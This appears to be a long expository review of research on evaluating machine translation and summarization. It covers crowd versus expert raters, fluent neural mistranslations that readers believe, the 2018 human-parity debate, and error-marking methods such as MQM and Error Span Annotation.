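In *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, Gillick and Liu (2010) tested whether workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, could replace experienced assessors like NIST's. They took eight systems from a 2009 evaluation of 100-word summaries on 44 topics. Experts had scored those summaries from 1 to 10 for overall quality and linguistic quality. The workers read two reference summaries, then scored each system's summary on the same two scales. Gillick and Liu added a third scale for information content, to encourage workers to judge content separately from readability.

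Two workers scored each summary at 7 cents a time, and the whole evaluation cost $55. The researchers rejected nearly 30% of the work because people had finished in under 25 seconds, often giving 10s for everything. (Raising the pay to 10 cents made the work worse.)

One of the eight systems was a baseline that copied the opening sentences of the most recent article. Its summaries read well because a journalist had written those sentences in that order, but they used nothing from the other nine articles.

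| Judges | Baseline's linguistic quality | Baseline's overall quality | Baseline's content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6.70 (1st of 8) | 3.64 (6th) | not scored |
| Mechanical Turk workers | 7.78 (1st) | 7.06 (1st) | 6.56 (4th) |

Both groups recognized the best writing, but only the experts marked the baseline down overall for what it left out. Across all eight systems, the Spearman correlation between the rankings for overall and linguistic quality is 0.31 for the experts and 0.98 for the workers. Without the baseline, the correlations are 0.61 and 0.96, so the groups also differ on the other systems.

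This comparison is more informative than the translation workshop's because both groups judged the same systems. If the summaries alone explained the close match between the workers' scores, the experts' scores should have matched as closely. Garbled writing also can't explain why the workers ranked the most readable system first overall. The remaining explanations are that the workers scored from a general impression or, as Gillick and Liu suggest, that readability is easier to identify than content. However, Gillick and Liu didn't isolate the effect of expertise, since the workers were also paid very little and never saw the articles.

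The separate content scale helped somewhat. Workers who ranked the baseline first overall ranked it fourth for content, so they had noticed that content was missing. But few differences between systems on that scale were significant, and two workers who scored the same summary for overall quality typically differed by 2.4 points. Gillick and Liu advise evaluators who use non-experts to have them score some summaries that experts have already rated, to see how far the two groups diverge.

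## How fluent mistranslations get past readers

Broken grammar used to be a sign that a machine translation might be wrong. Errors by neural systems, which began to replace statistical ones around 2016, show this sign much less often, because these systems can produce fluent sentences that have little to do with the source. Readers who see only the translation mostly accept such sentences, but it is less clear how often they encounter them.

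### What neural systems changed

Phrase-based statistical systems, the usual kind before neural ones, collected translations of short phrases from human-translated texts and pieced them together. When they met an unfamiliar word, they often copied it into the output unchanged. A neural system writes the translation a word or part of a word at a time, basing each choice on the whole source sentence and everything it has written so far. Its output is usually smoother. Bentivogli, Bisazza and colleagues (2016) compared the two kinds of system on English–German translation in *Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation Quality*, and later researchers cite the study as evidence that neural output is more fluent. But because a neural system also draws on its own output, it can keep writing fluently when it has taken very little from the source.

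In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained neural and statistical systems on each of five kinds of German–English text, then tested each system on the other four. One test sentence was the film subtitle "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you").

| Training text | Neural translation | Statistical translation |
|---|---|---|
| Koran | Take heed of your own souls. | And you see. |
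| Computing | Switches to paused. | To Schaue by itself. |
| Medicine | EMEA / MB / 049 / 01-EN-Final Work progamme for 2002 | Schaue by dich around. |
| Law | Sughum gravecorn. | In order to implement dich Schaue. |

A reader who knows no German can tell that "Schaue by dich around" is a failed translation, but not that "Take heed of your own souls" is one. The contrast between the statistical and neural systems isn't absolute, since the neural legal system produced gibberish and the statistical system's "And you see" looks plausible.

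Too little training data had a similar effect. A neural system trained on about 400,000 words translated "A Republican strategy to counter the re-election of Obama" into Spanish that means roughly "a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination". When trained on 12 million words, it translated the sentence correctly.

Neural systems could also fail on the kind of text they were trained on. In one German news sentence, police surrounded (*einkesselte*) a man. The statistical system left the German verb in its translation, but the neural one wrote "police stabbed him". Koehn and Knowles also estimated that the neural system dropped 3,769 of 64,379 source words (5.9%) and the statistical one 2,274 (3.5%), although the two had the same BLEU score. Some of those words may not have needed an English counterpart, but readers of the neural translation would probably not have noticed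 when a necessary word was missing.

### An experiment on trust

Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, tested how misleading translations affect people's trust in a system. They recruited adults in the US through a survey company and analysed 89 responses. Participants read five machine translations of news passages, which the survey presented as the work of a single system. For each one, they

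1. read the machine translation and rated their trust in it and in the system,
2. chose which of two opposite summaries matched it,
3. read a human translation of the same passage and said whether their opinion had changed.

Everyone saw the same good translations first, second, third and fifth. The fourth was another good translation for 29 people, a disfluent one for 32 and a misleading one for 28. Different systems had produced these three translations from the same passage, so the topic couldn't explain a difference between the groups. The second step ensured that people had understood what the translation said, so the correct answer for the misleading translation was the one that matched its mistaken meaning.

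Martindale and Carpuat expected the misleading translation to reduce trust the most. In an earlier experiment with a face-recognition aid, people lost more trust after accepting a wrong suggestion than after rejecting one. A misleading translation should have the same effect, because the reader believes it and then learns from the human translation that it was wrong.

The result was the opposite. Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the disfluent translation, then recovered completely after the next good one. After the misleading translation it fell by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the control group. Showing people the correct meaning in a human translation made no measurable difference to their trust in the misleading translation itself, which averaged 3.00 before and 3.11 afterwards.

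The misleading group had only 28 people, so its average change in trust is uncertain. Individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.50, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the average from a fall of about 0.8 to a rise of about 0.4. That excludes a fall as large as the one after the disfluent translation (1.19), but not a moderate loss of trust. The groups also differed before the experiment, when 57% of the misleading group had a positive opinion of machine translation, compared with 31% of the disfluent group.

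Each condition had only one example, and the disfluent one had problems besides bad grammar. Raters gave it a fairly low adequacy score, and half of the people who answered every other comprehension question correctly got the question about it wrong. Readers may have lost trust because they couldn't work out what the passage meant, rather than because they disliked the English.

The study's biggest gap is that Martindale and Carpuat did not repeat the comprehension question after showing participants the human translation. Some participants may have noticed that it contradicted the machine translation but not minded much because they had nothing at stake, while others may have skimmed it and missed the contradiction. Martindale and Carpuat call their work a pilot study and suggest repeating the question in future studies. They also offer two possible explanations, that fluency matters more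 to users or that adequacy is harder for them to judge.

### Counting misleading translations

Misleading translations seemed to be rare. Martindale and Carpuat counted 434 (0.99%) among the 43,911 segments that systems submitted to the 2016 translation conference. They had picked their examples by looking for translations that human raters scored high on fluency and low on adequacy. If they counted the same way, the figure could be too low, because a rater fooled by a fluent translation would also have given it a good adequacy score.

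A year later, Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation*, replaced the raters with a program. It flags a translation *h* with reference *r* if

$$\text{fluency}(h) > \tau_f \quad \text{and} \quad \text{adequacy}(h, r) < \tau_a$$

where $\tau_f$ and $\tau_a$ are thresholds. The fluency score depends on how predictable each word is. If $p_5$ is a word's probability given the four words before it and $p_1$ is its overall frequency, the word scores

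$$-\frac{\log p_5}{\log p_1}$$

A word that makes up 1 in 1,000 words of English but has a 1 in 10 chance of coming next scores −0.33. If that chance is 1 in a million, the word scores −2. The program averages the middle half of a sentence's word scores so that a single odd word doesn't decide the result. For adequacy, it uses BLEU and a comparison of word meanings, and both have to be low.

The researchers set the first threshold so that 90% of human-written sentences passed as fluent, and the second so that 99% of deliberately mismatched sentence pairs failed as inadequate. Then they ran the program on the output of 36 systems that translated TED talks from six languages into English. Half of the systems were neural and half were statistical, and they were trained on general text, TED talks or both.

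The program flagged less than 2% of segments for every system. It consistently flagged more for neural systems than for statistical ones, and the gap was widest among systems with low BLEU scores. The worst system was a neural Chinese–English one trained without any TED talks. It translated a sentence about crows teaching their young as "i 'm afraid i 'm not going to have to go to bed", which resembles film dialogue. Film subtitles were part of its training data. Further training on TED talks reduced such errors.

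These percentages are rough. Human raters agreed with only 61% of the program's "fluent" labels, so it probably flags too many segments. But the adequacy threshold catches only translations that are about as far from the reference as a random sentence, so it would easily miss one that drops a "not". The study therefore supports the comparison between neural and statistical systems better than it supports the claim that misleading translations are rare.

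### What readers believe

Fluency is only a proxy for what matters here, whether a reader accepts the translation. *Machine Translation Believability* (Martindale, Duh and Carpuat, 2021) measured this directly. It defines a translation's believability as how likely a reader who doesn't understand the source thinks the translation is to match its meaning.

Sixty-three salaried translators rated neural machine translations of TED talks from Arabic, Farsi and Korean into English. They scored fluency and believability from the English alone, then saw the source and scored adequacy. The researchers standardized each rater's scores, as in direct assessment, and called a segment fluent, believable or adequate if its average standardized score on that measure was above zero.

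Raters believed 93% of the fluent segments and 10% of the disfluent ones. Believability correlated at 0.94 with fluency but only 0.73 with adequacy. Of the inadequate segments, 22% were believable, or about 11% of all segments. (A table in the paper could be read as giving 22% as a share of all segments, but that would hardly fit the 0.73 correlation.) Segments were classed as inadequate if they fell below the rater's average, which doesn't always mean they were seriously wrong, so the 11% is not comparable with the 1% from 2016.

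One speaker said that the negative of a film called *Sputnik* was downtown and wasn't touched by a fire. A believable translation was "'putnik' was an interactive film". An unbelievable one, "sputnik was downtown, didn't look, never touched", kept much more of the meaning, so a reader who trusted the more fluent translation would have been misled.

Readers can catch a fluent mistranslation when the sentence makes no sense. Raters found "we need a human body. we should eat it" perfectly fluent but didn't believe it. They disbelieved only 7% of fluent segments, though, and readers will miss a plausible mistake.

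The share of inadequate segments that raters believed was 26% for the Arabic system, which had the highest BLEU score, 19% for Farsi, which was in between, and 22% for Korean, the weakest. Results from three systems aren't enough to establish that better systems make more convincing mistakes.

### Wrong words that make sense

One wrong word can make a mostly correct sentence misleading. Popović (2020), in *Relations between comprehensibility and adequacy errors in machine translation output*, therefore had annotators mark individual words. The texts were 222 English film and product reviews that Google, Bing and Amazon's online systems had translated into Croatian and Serbian. Annotators first read only the translation and marked whatever they couldn't understand. About two weeks later, they compared it with the English and marked any changes in meaning.

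They found major errors of meaning in 1,963 words, about a tenth of the text.

| What annotators had thought on first reading | Share of words with major errors of meaning |
|---|---|
| No problem | 30.0% |
| Slightly hard to understand | 24.9% |
| Incomprehensible | 45.1% |

In one review, the system translated "the mummy's ghost" into a phrase meaning "the mother's ghost", which looks correct to a reader who can't see the English. The system had picked the wrong sense of an ambiguous word, which was the most common type of error among the words that had seemed fine.

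Omissions were even harder to spot. Annotators made 71.5% of their omission marks only after seeing the source and 9.3% on both readings. The other 19.2% were false alarms from the first reading, where nothing was missing. Without the source, then, annotators missed almost nine in ten real omissions and had more false alarms than correct detections.

Judging a translation by how easily it reads can also mean rejecting correct words. Annotators found 660 correct words incomprehensible, slightly more than the 588 wrong words they had accepted without question. In a third of the 660 cases, errors in the surrounding words had made the correct word hard to follow.

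The annotators were computational linguistics researchers and students who knew English well, so they could sometimes have guessed what the original said. This might have helped them notice errors or make sense of odd phrases. Popović suggests repeating the first reading with people who don't know the source language.

The different estimates of how common the problem is turn out to depend largely on what each study counted.

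| Study | What counted as misleading | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Martindale and Carpuat | Fluent segments with low adequacy | 0.99% of segments |
| Martindale and colleagues (2019) | Fluent segments with almost nothing in common with the reference | Under 2% of segments |
| Martindale and colleagues (2021) | Believable segments with below-average adequacy | About 11% of segments |
| Popović | Comprehensible words with the wrong meaning | 3% of words |

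Popović's 3% amounts to roughly four misleading words in every ten sentences, since the reviews had about 13 words per sentence. Neural systems seldom replaced a whole sentence with a fluent but invented one. They got single words wrong far more often, and one wrong word can change the meaning of a sentence, as when "mummy" becomes "mother".

### Museum visitors and a lost item

A mistranslation matters most when someone believes it and acts on it. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, studied this at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington. They analysed responses from 452 visitors, who had to help a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps and find something she had lost. Of these, 63 knew no Spanish, 353 knew some and 36 knew it well.

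Visitors saw four short messages in Spanish with an English translation. For each, they said whether the translation seemed correct, unclear or problematic. Then they chose which of two photographs showed the place in the Spanish message, rated their confidence and learned whether they had chosen correctly. The first and last translations were right. The two in the middle contained errors, and the researchers assigned each visitor at random to one type:

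- Fluency errors were odd enough to notice in English, as in "I touched the white speakers hanging from the aol" (the source said "tree"). They didn't affect which photograph seemed right.
- Adequacy errors without impact changed the meaning, but the wrong meaning still pointed to the right photograph.
- Adequacy errors with impact pointed to the wrong photograph.

The same mistranslation could be either kind of adequacy error, depending on the photographs shown with it. *Había varias pantallas chicas* means "There were several small screens", but it was translated as "There were several girls in glasses". In one condition, the correct photograph showed a globe with screens on which women in glasses appeared, so the error did no harm. In the other, the correct photograph showed a set of framed screens and the wrong one showed an audience watching a picture of a girl in glasses, so the error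 could mislead readers.

Unlike with the other errors, a reader could spot the fluency errors without knowing any Spanish. They also affected meaning, since "aol" does not convey "tree". The table shows which errors made a statistically significant difference to each group, compared with correct translations.

| Knowledge of Spanish | Visitors | Rated fluency errors as worse | Rated adequacy errors as worse | Chose the wrong photograph more often after errors with impact |
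|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | No | No | Yes |
| Some | 353 | Yes | No | Yes |
| High | 36 | Yes | Yes | No |

The middle row, for people with some Spanish, is the most reliable because that group was by far the largest. They noticed the clumsy English but not the changed meaning, and they still chose the wrong photograph even though the Spanish was on the screen.

Surprisingly, visitors who knew no Spanish didn't mark down even the fluency errors, which native English speakers had noticed when the researchers tested the materials. Perhaps people who can't read the source blame the original for odd wording. But each condition had only about 21 such visitors, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. It also found that errors didn't affect the choices of people with good Spanish, but with about a dozen of them per condition, it could easily have missed an effect there too.

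Participants who knew more Spanish were more confident in their choice of photograph, but confidence did not depend significantly on the type of error. People misled by a translation gave no clear sign of suspecting it. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who don't know the source language rely on bad translations because they have no strategy for assessing them, not because they are sure the translations are right.

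Afterwards, visitors rated their willingness to use the translator again on a five-point scale. The average was 3.00 for those who had seen harmless adequacy errors, 2.90 for those who had seen harmful ones and 2.81 for those who had seen fluency errors. Both lower averages differed significantly from 3.00, but the differences were very small. Fluency errors put visitors off even when they did no harm, much as in the trust experiment, while adequacy errors did so only when visitors had been led to a wrong answer and told about it. Martindale and Carpuat's participants had only been shown a better translation, which may be why the misleading example had so little effect on them.

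Visitors who encountered harmful errors were also more likely to say they had compared the Spanish with the English, evidently because they had learned to check after losing points. The comparison didn't help those who knew too little Spanish.

### Translations by large language models

Most of this evidence comes from neural systems built only for translation, but many people now use chatbots to translate. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual ability in large language models, found that most models preserve meaning competently when they translate well-resourced languages. The wholly invented translations that Koehn and Knowles found should therefore be much less common in those languages. The result is weaker evidence about languages with little training text, and lack of data was one of the conditions that produced such inventions in 2017.

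The same models were close to chance at judging whether a sentence was grammatically correct, and they missed errors more often than they marked correct sentences as wrong. A model's fluency is therefore a poor guide to whether it can check someone else's writing.

Gain and colleagues argue that fluent translations by language models can still hide errors that readers notice only when they compare the translation with the source. They cite a 2019 paper, written before people commonly used such models to translate, so it supports the general point better than the claim about current models. The museum study offers more direct evidence. Xiao and colleagues obtained some of their mistranslations from GPT-4, ChatGPT and a small Llama model. They sampled many outputs, sometimes altered the Spanish to provoke mistakes, and kept the examples that suited the experiment. Language models can evidently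 produce errors that readers miss, but examples selected this way can't show how often that happens in ordinary use.

### Being unable to check and not checking

Readers can miss a mistranslation because of bias or because they have no way to check it. Museum visitors who knew no Spanish could not compare the translation with the source, however carefully they read, so it would be unfair to call their mistake a bias. They needed outside help, such as a warning that a translation may be unreliable. Xiao and colleagues also point to tools that answer the same questions from the source and from the translation, then look for answers that differ.

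A rater who knows both languages and has the source text can check the translation against it. If that rater approves a misleading translation, the cause is haste, unclear instructions or too much reliance on a general impression. Better instructions or more time could help that rater, but not a reader who doesn't know the source language.

Some readers can't check a translation against its source but have another way to catch errors. A rater who has only a reference translation can catch errors that contradict it, but not errors that it shares. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The officers couldn't read the post, but they could have asked an Arabic speaker and chose not to, as Martindale and colleagues note in their believability paper.

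Evaluators can also make little use of the source even when they have it. This is true of COMET, the automatic metric that Gain and colleagues tested, and it can be true of human raters. In the RoSE summarization study, raters' scores with the article closely followed the scores that raters gave without it.

For translation, the evidence that raters fail to check is less direct. The closest comes from Martindale and Carpuat, whose participants didn't lower their ratings even after seeing a correct translation, but these were ordinary readers whom nobody had asked to look for errors. Popović's annotators accepted 588 wrong words when they first read the translation, then marked every one as a major error when instructed to compare it with the English. A second reading without the English might have revealed a few of these errors, but probably not that the ghost was supposed to be a mummy's.

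## How translation evaluation was redesigned to expose errors of meaning

In March 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. The judges were bilingual and had the source text, so they could check the meaning. Two other groups re-examined the same translations and concluded that the evaluation had hidden many of the system's errors.

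### The claim of human parity

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined a system as reaching human parity if its scores from human raters did not differ significantly from those of human translations. Bilingual crowd workers saw one source sentence and one translation at a time, and used direct assessment to score how accurately the translation conveyed the source's meaning. The best system averaged 69.0 out of 100 and a newly commissioned professional translation averaged 68.5, with more than 1,800 ratings each.

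The researchers took many precautions, including planting damaged translations to catch careless workers and repeating the evaluation on different samples of sentences. But they defined parity as failing to find a difference, which made it easier to reach when raters noticed less.

Several features of the design could have kept raters from noticing errors. The raters were not professional translators, and they judged sentences in random order, without the rest of the article. Half of the Chinese "source" sentences had themselves been translated from English.

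### Whole articles instead of single sentences

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators with at least three years' experience to compare the Microsoft output with the professional translation. They used only articles originally written in Chinese. Raters saw the two versions side by side, without knowing which was which, and picked the better one or called a tie. Some had the Chinese source and judged how well each version conveyed its meaning, while others saw only the translations and judged the quality of the English.

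| What raters judged | Preferred the machine | Preferred the human | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 49.5% | 41.4% | 9.1% |
| Meaning, whole articles | 37.0% | 52.0% | 11.0% |
| English, single sentences | 31.7% | 51.0% | 17.3% |
| English, whole articles | 22.0% | 49.5% | 28.5% |

The preference for the human translation was significant in every row except the first. Hiring professionals therefore did not by itself change the result for meaning. When professionals judged the meaning of isolated sentences, they too showed no significant preference, and they preferred the human translation only when they had the whole article.

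One article about a new app shows why. The human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The system, which translated each sentence separately, called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only one of these sentences may well accept the name, but someone reading the whole article would easily notice the inconsistency.

The machine did worse on fluency than on meaning, which surprised the researchers because fluency was supposed to be the strength of neural systems. They suggest that the raters who judged meaning, most of them native Chinese speakers, may have been more tolerant of literal translations. The study was small, with four raters for each question, and their agreement was low (kappa between 0.13 and 0.32).

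### Expert raters and original source texts

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, looked at the other two features of the design. Two professional translators and three language-technology researchers ranked the professional translation, Microsoft's and Google's for up to 503 sentences. They read the sentences in order and could see the neighbouring source sentences. The statistical method TrueSkill turned the rankings into a score for each translation.

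| Sentences and raters | Human | Microsoft | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originally English, all raters | 0.77 | 1.06 | No |
| Originally Chinese, all raters | 1.94 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Originally Chinese, professionals only | 2.25 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Originally Chinese, researchers only | 1.32 | 0.94 | No |

Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, which makes it easier for a machine to translate again. The sentences originally written in Chinese had a more varied vocabulary than those translated from English, with a 13% higher ratio of distinct words to total words. The translated sentences also contained mistakes, which handicapped the human translators working from them.

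The two professional translators agreed with each other more than the researchers did (kappa 0.25 against 0.13), but a sample of two is too small to be reliable.

Toral and colleagues also reanalysed the scores that Microsoft's own crowd workers had given. When they analysed only the sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored significantly higher, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale. For the other sentences, the lead disappeared. The claim of parity therefore depended partly on the choice of test sentences, and removing the unsuitable half overturned it without hiring new raters or showing them whole articles.

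### A human translation that lost meaning

The two groups then worked together on *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). They ordered a second human translation of the Chinese articles from another company, whose process included a check by a native English speaker. Aggressive editing for fluency removed some of the meaning. For example, the edited version dropped "recently" from a sentence about how executives of the retailer Suning had recently been meeting Apple.

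Professional translators who judged whole articles for meaning preferred the first human translation 64% of the time and the edited one 27%. They preferred the edited translation to the one from Microsoft's system by 50% to 41%, but the difference was not significant. A bilingual researcher who didn't know where each version came from checked 150 sentences. Words that mattered to the meaning were missing from 62 sentences of the edited translation, 34 of the machine's and 22 of the first human translation.

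The editing did not clearly improve the English either. Raters who judged fluency over whole articles preferred the edited version 44% to 34%, but this difference was also not significant. Someone who compared the machine with only the edited version could have wrongly concluded that the machine conveyed meaning as well as people do, because this particular human translation conveyed it unusually badly.

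The 2020 paper makes five recommendations:

1. Use professional translators as raters.
2. Evaluate documents, not isolated sentences.
3. Evaluate fluency as well as adequacy.
4. Don't heavily edit the human translations for fluency.
5. Use source texts originally written in the source language.

By then, WMT, the annual translation conference, had begun to use original source texts and give raters the surrounding document. An English–Czech system had scored significantly higher than the human translation at the 2018 conference, but it scored significantly lower under the new rules in 2019.

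The third recommendation was to bring back fluency scores, even though the aim was to expose errors of meaning. This went against WMT's 2017 decision to collect only adequacy scores, but raters in these experiments saw the machine's weaknesses more clearly when they judged the fluency of the English separately.

### How MQM turns errors into a score

Better raters with more context can still overlook a wrong word if all they have to provide is an overall score. MQM, which came out of two EU research projects, has them record what is wrong and leaves the arithmetic to the evaluator. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, used a version that works as follows:

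1. The rater reads the translation beside its source, in the context of the whole document, and highlights each error as precisely as possible.
2. The rater assigns each error a category, such as accuracy (including mistranslations, omissions and additions), fluency (including grammar and punctuation), terminology or style.
3. The rater chooses a severity. A major error could confuse or mislead a reader, a minor one is noticeable but harmless to the meaning, and a neutral mark records a personal preference.
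4. The evaluator adds up fixed weights for the errors and averages the totals of all raters.

| Type of error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |
| Other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral mark | 0 |

In symbols, if $R$ raters judge a segment, $E_i$ is the set of errors that rater $i$ marks and $w(e)$ is the weight of error $e$, then

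$$\text{MQM score} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\,\sum_{e \in E_i} w(e)$$

Lower is better. Raters mark at most five errors in a segment, so the score runs from 0 to 25.

Take the German sentence *Das Medikament darf nicht zusammen mit Alkohol eingenommen werden*, which warns that a medicine must not be taken with alcohol, and two invented translations:

- Smooth: "The medicine may be taken together with alcohol."
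- Clumsy: "The medicament must not together with alcohol be taken"

The smooth version has lost the negation, a major accuracy error that scores 5. The clumsy version has minor errors for "medicament" and the word order, plus a minor punctuation error for the missing full stop, for a total of 2.1. The clumsy version therefore rates better, which is right because it won't harm anyone.

But suppose there are three raters and one of them calls the word order a major error. The clumsy version's score rises to (2.1 + 2.1 + 6.1)/3 = 3.4. If one of them also overlooks the lost negation, the smooth version's score falls to (5 + 5 + 0)/3 = 3.3, and it wins with the lower score. MQM penalizes an error of meaning heavily once a rater has seen it, and it can encourage raters to look for such errors, but it can't guarantee that they will find them.

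### What happened when professionals marked the errors

Freitag and colleagues had professional translators apply MQM to leading entries from the 2020 conference, and three of them rated every segment. For Chinese–English, the conference had relied on crowd workers who compared each translation with a reference without seeing the source. The table ranks the nine translations that both groups judged.

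| Translation | Rank by conference ratings | Rank by MQM | MQM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-B | 9 | 1 | 3.62 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 2 | 5.03 |
| WeChat_AI | 3 | 3 | 5.13 |
| Tencent_Translation | 4 | 4 | 5.19 |
| OPPO | 7 | 5 | 5.20 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 6 | 5.34 |
| DeepMind | 6 | 7 | 5.41 |
| DiDi_NLP | 2 | 8 | 5.48 |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 5.85 |

The crowd workers had ranked a professional human translation last, below all eight machine translations, but the translators ranked it first by a wide margin. Another human translation, which had no conference rank, did slightly better, with a score of 3.43. Much of the disagreement between the two rankings comes from this one translation that the crowd workers placed last. The rank correlation is −0.05 for all nine translations and 0.36 for the eight machines alone, though with so few systems neither figure is precise.

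For English–German, the conference's raters were researchers and translators who could see the source, but MQM still changed the order considerably. The three human translations took the top three places, though the conference's raters had ranked one of them last of ten. The writers of that translation had paraphrased an existing one as freely as they could. Freitag and colleagues think that less expert raters favour literal translations because these are easier to check.

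Most of the change in ranking seems to have come from having professionals judge against the source, rather than from MQM itself. Freitag and colleagues had a separate group of professionals give each segment a simple score from 0 to 6. These raters also put the human translations first, and they ranked the systems in much the same order as MQM did. Crowd workers who used the same scale put one of the Chinese–English human translations second and the other seventh. MQM showed a wider gap between people and machines, and it separated that gap by type of error. In English–German, the machines had 3.3 times as many error points as people for accuracy but only 2.1 times as many for fluency.

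### Prices, weights and disagreement

In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) estimate that MQM can cost up to ten times as much per segment as direct assessment, partly because trained raters can charge twice as much as other bilingual raters. For some languages, trained raters may not exist. Freitag and colleagues calculated that a dependable ranking needs about 950 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English.

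The weights are also a convention. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error and settled on 5 because it gave stable rankings that still distinguished between systems. Neither criterion measures how much harm an error does. The original MQM guidelines recommend 10 for a major error and 100 for a critical one, but Freitag and colleagues dropped the critical level because what counts as critical depends on how the text is used. The lost negation in a medical warning would probably count as critical.

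Raters differ in what they consider an error. Among the six professionals who marked the Chinese–English translations, the strictest gave an average of 6.27 error points per segment and the most lenient 3.50. When Kocmi and colleagues had a new team apply MQM to English–German translations from the 2023 conference, the team marked 0.53 errors per segment, compared with the original team's 3.37. Yet the two teams ordered 94.9% of the pairs of systems the same way. A strict team marks more errors in every system, so strictness affects the scores much more than the ranking. MQM scores from different teams are therefore not comparable.

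Length also affects the penalty. Doubling the length of a segment with two major errors, and the number of errors with it, raises the penalty from 10 to 20 although the quality is the same. The limit of five errors per segment restricts this effect, but it also means that any errors beyond the fifth add no penalty.

### Error spans and a score from the rater

Kocmi and colleagues proposed Error Span Annotation as a less expensive way to mark errors. Raters highlight each error and label it major or minor, with a special tag for omissions, but don't assign categories. They then score the segment from 0 to 100 with their marks still visible. Scoring the segment directly avoids the fixed weights, and the score doesn't automatically get worse as the text gets longer.

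In a test on 13 English–German translations, the new method was 32% faster than MQM. It agreed with the conference's original MQM ranking as often as the repeat of MQM did, although its raters had no MQM training. Ordinary direct assessment with more detailed scale labels, which the conference had used since 2022, agreed less often and placed the human translation in the second group of systems, whereas MQM placed it alone at the top. About 60% of the errors MQM raters marked in that translation concerned fluency or style, so raters who gave only a score may have penalized its writing too heavily.

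A final score still allows the rater's general impression to affect the result. The hope is that someone who has just marked a missing "not" as a major error won't then give the sentence 90. The raters' direct scores matched the MQM ranking better than scores calculated from their marks alone, which suggests that the raters' judgment added something useful. But Kocmi and colleagues used MQM as the standard for this comparison, so it can't show which method measures meaning better.

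Professional translators used Error Span Annotation at the 2024 conference, according to *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), and it remained the method for most language pairs in 2025. Zouhar and colleagues have since developed a contrastive version that shows several translations of the same document at once, so a rater who finds an error in one knows to check the same place in the others. The 2026 conference also appears to be moving toward contrastive evaluation. *Pearmut* (2026), a paper on annotation software, lists the forthcoming overview of the conference's results under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

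Zouhar and colleagues tested their version on English–Japanese translations from the 2025 conference. Showing three translations together cut the time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds and reduced the average disagreement between two raters from 20 to 17 points. The neighbouring translations affected scores only slightly, although a translation tended to score a little lower when shown with a much better one.

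This test also bears on human parity. Four of the nine machine systems scored higher than the professional human translation when raters saw one translation at a time, but only two did when raters saw three at a time. Those two were Gemini 2.5 Pro with 83.2 and Algharb with 82.6, against 81.3 for the human translation. Closer comparison helped the human translation, much as it had in 2018, but this time the human translation did not come first. The gaps are small, and the test covered only 97 segments and one human translation. But the raters were professional translators who had the source and whole documents, so the objections to Microsoft's evaluation don't account for this result.

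### Why one number may not be enough

Every method that produces a single score must weigh meaning against fluency. MQM does this with explicit weights, under which one major mistranslation lowers the score as much as five awkward phrases, while direct assessment leaves the weighting to each rater's private judgment.

This would matter little if accurate translations were always the natural ones too. Lim and colleagues argued in 2024 that accuracy and fluency rise together across a whole collection of translations but trade off among translations of the same sentence. Invented scores show how both can be true:

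| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sentence, literal version | 9 | 8 |
| Easy sentence, free version | 8 | 9 |
| Hard sentence, literal version | 5 | 4 |
| Hard sentence, free version | 4 | 5 |

Accuracy and fluency correlate at 0.88 over all four rows because the easy sentence scores well on both. But within each sentence, the version that scores a point higher on accuracy scores a point lower on fluency. The high correlations that led the 2007 workshop to doubt the distinction between adequacy and fluency came from averages over many sentences, so they are compatible with a trade-off.

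Flamich and colleagues went further in 2025 and proved mathematically that accuracy and naturalness trade off, so no single score can fully describe a system. They recommend reporting the two separately, as coordinates of a point on a graph. A system that translates every detail stiffly could get the same total score as one that reads beautifully but drops details, even though a lawyer would want the first and a novelist the second.

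Freitag and colleagues found that human translators made fewer errors than machines in most categories, but more unsupported additions and, in Chinese–English, more omissions. They suspect that people, too, sometimes give up a little accuracy to make a sentence read better. The translation that lost meaning through editing is an extreme case of this.

Some fluent mistakes can be corrected without making the translation less fluent. Restoring the "not" to the smooth medical warning, for example, would make it accurate and leave it just as natural. A system faces the trade-off between accuracy and fluency only after it has fixed errors like this.

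### Which text should decide

An evaluator also has to choose what raters compare the translation with. Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, tested whether the reference translation influences raters' scores. Twenty English speakers, in four groups, scored the same 100 machine translations from Chinese on a five-point adequacy scale. Each group had a different professional translation as its reference. The groups' average scores ranged from 1.98 to 2.74.

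One machine translation read "But all this is beyond the control of you". Raters who compared it with the reference "But all this is beyond your control" gave it an average score of 3.4, while those who compared it with "However, you cannot choose yourself" gave it only 2.0. Raters were supposed to recognize different ways of expressing the same meaning, but they evidently rewarded similar wording or took a freer reference to mean something else.

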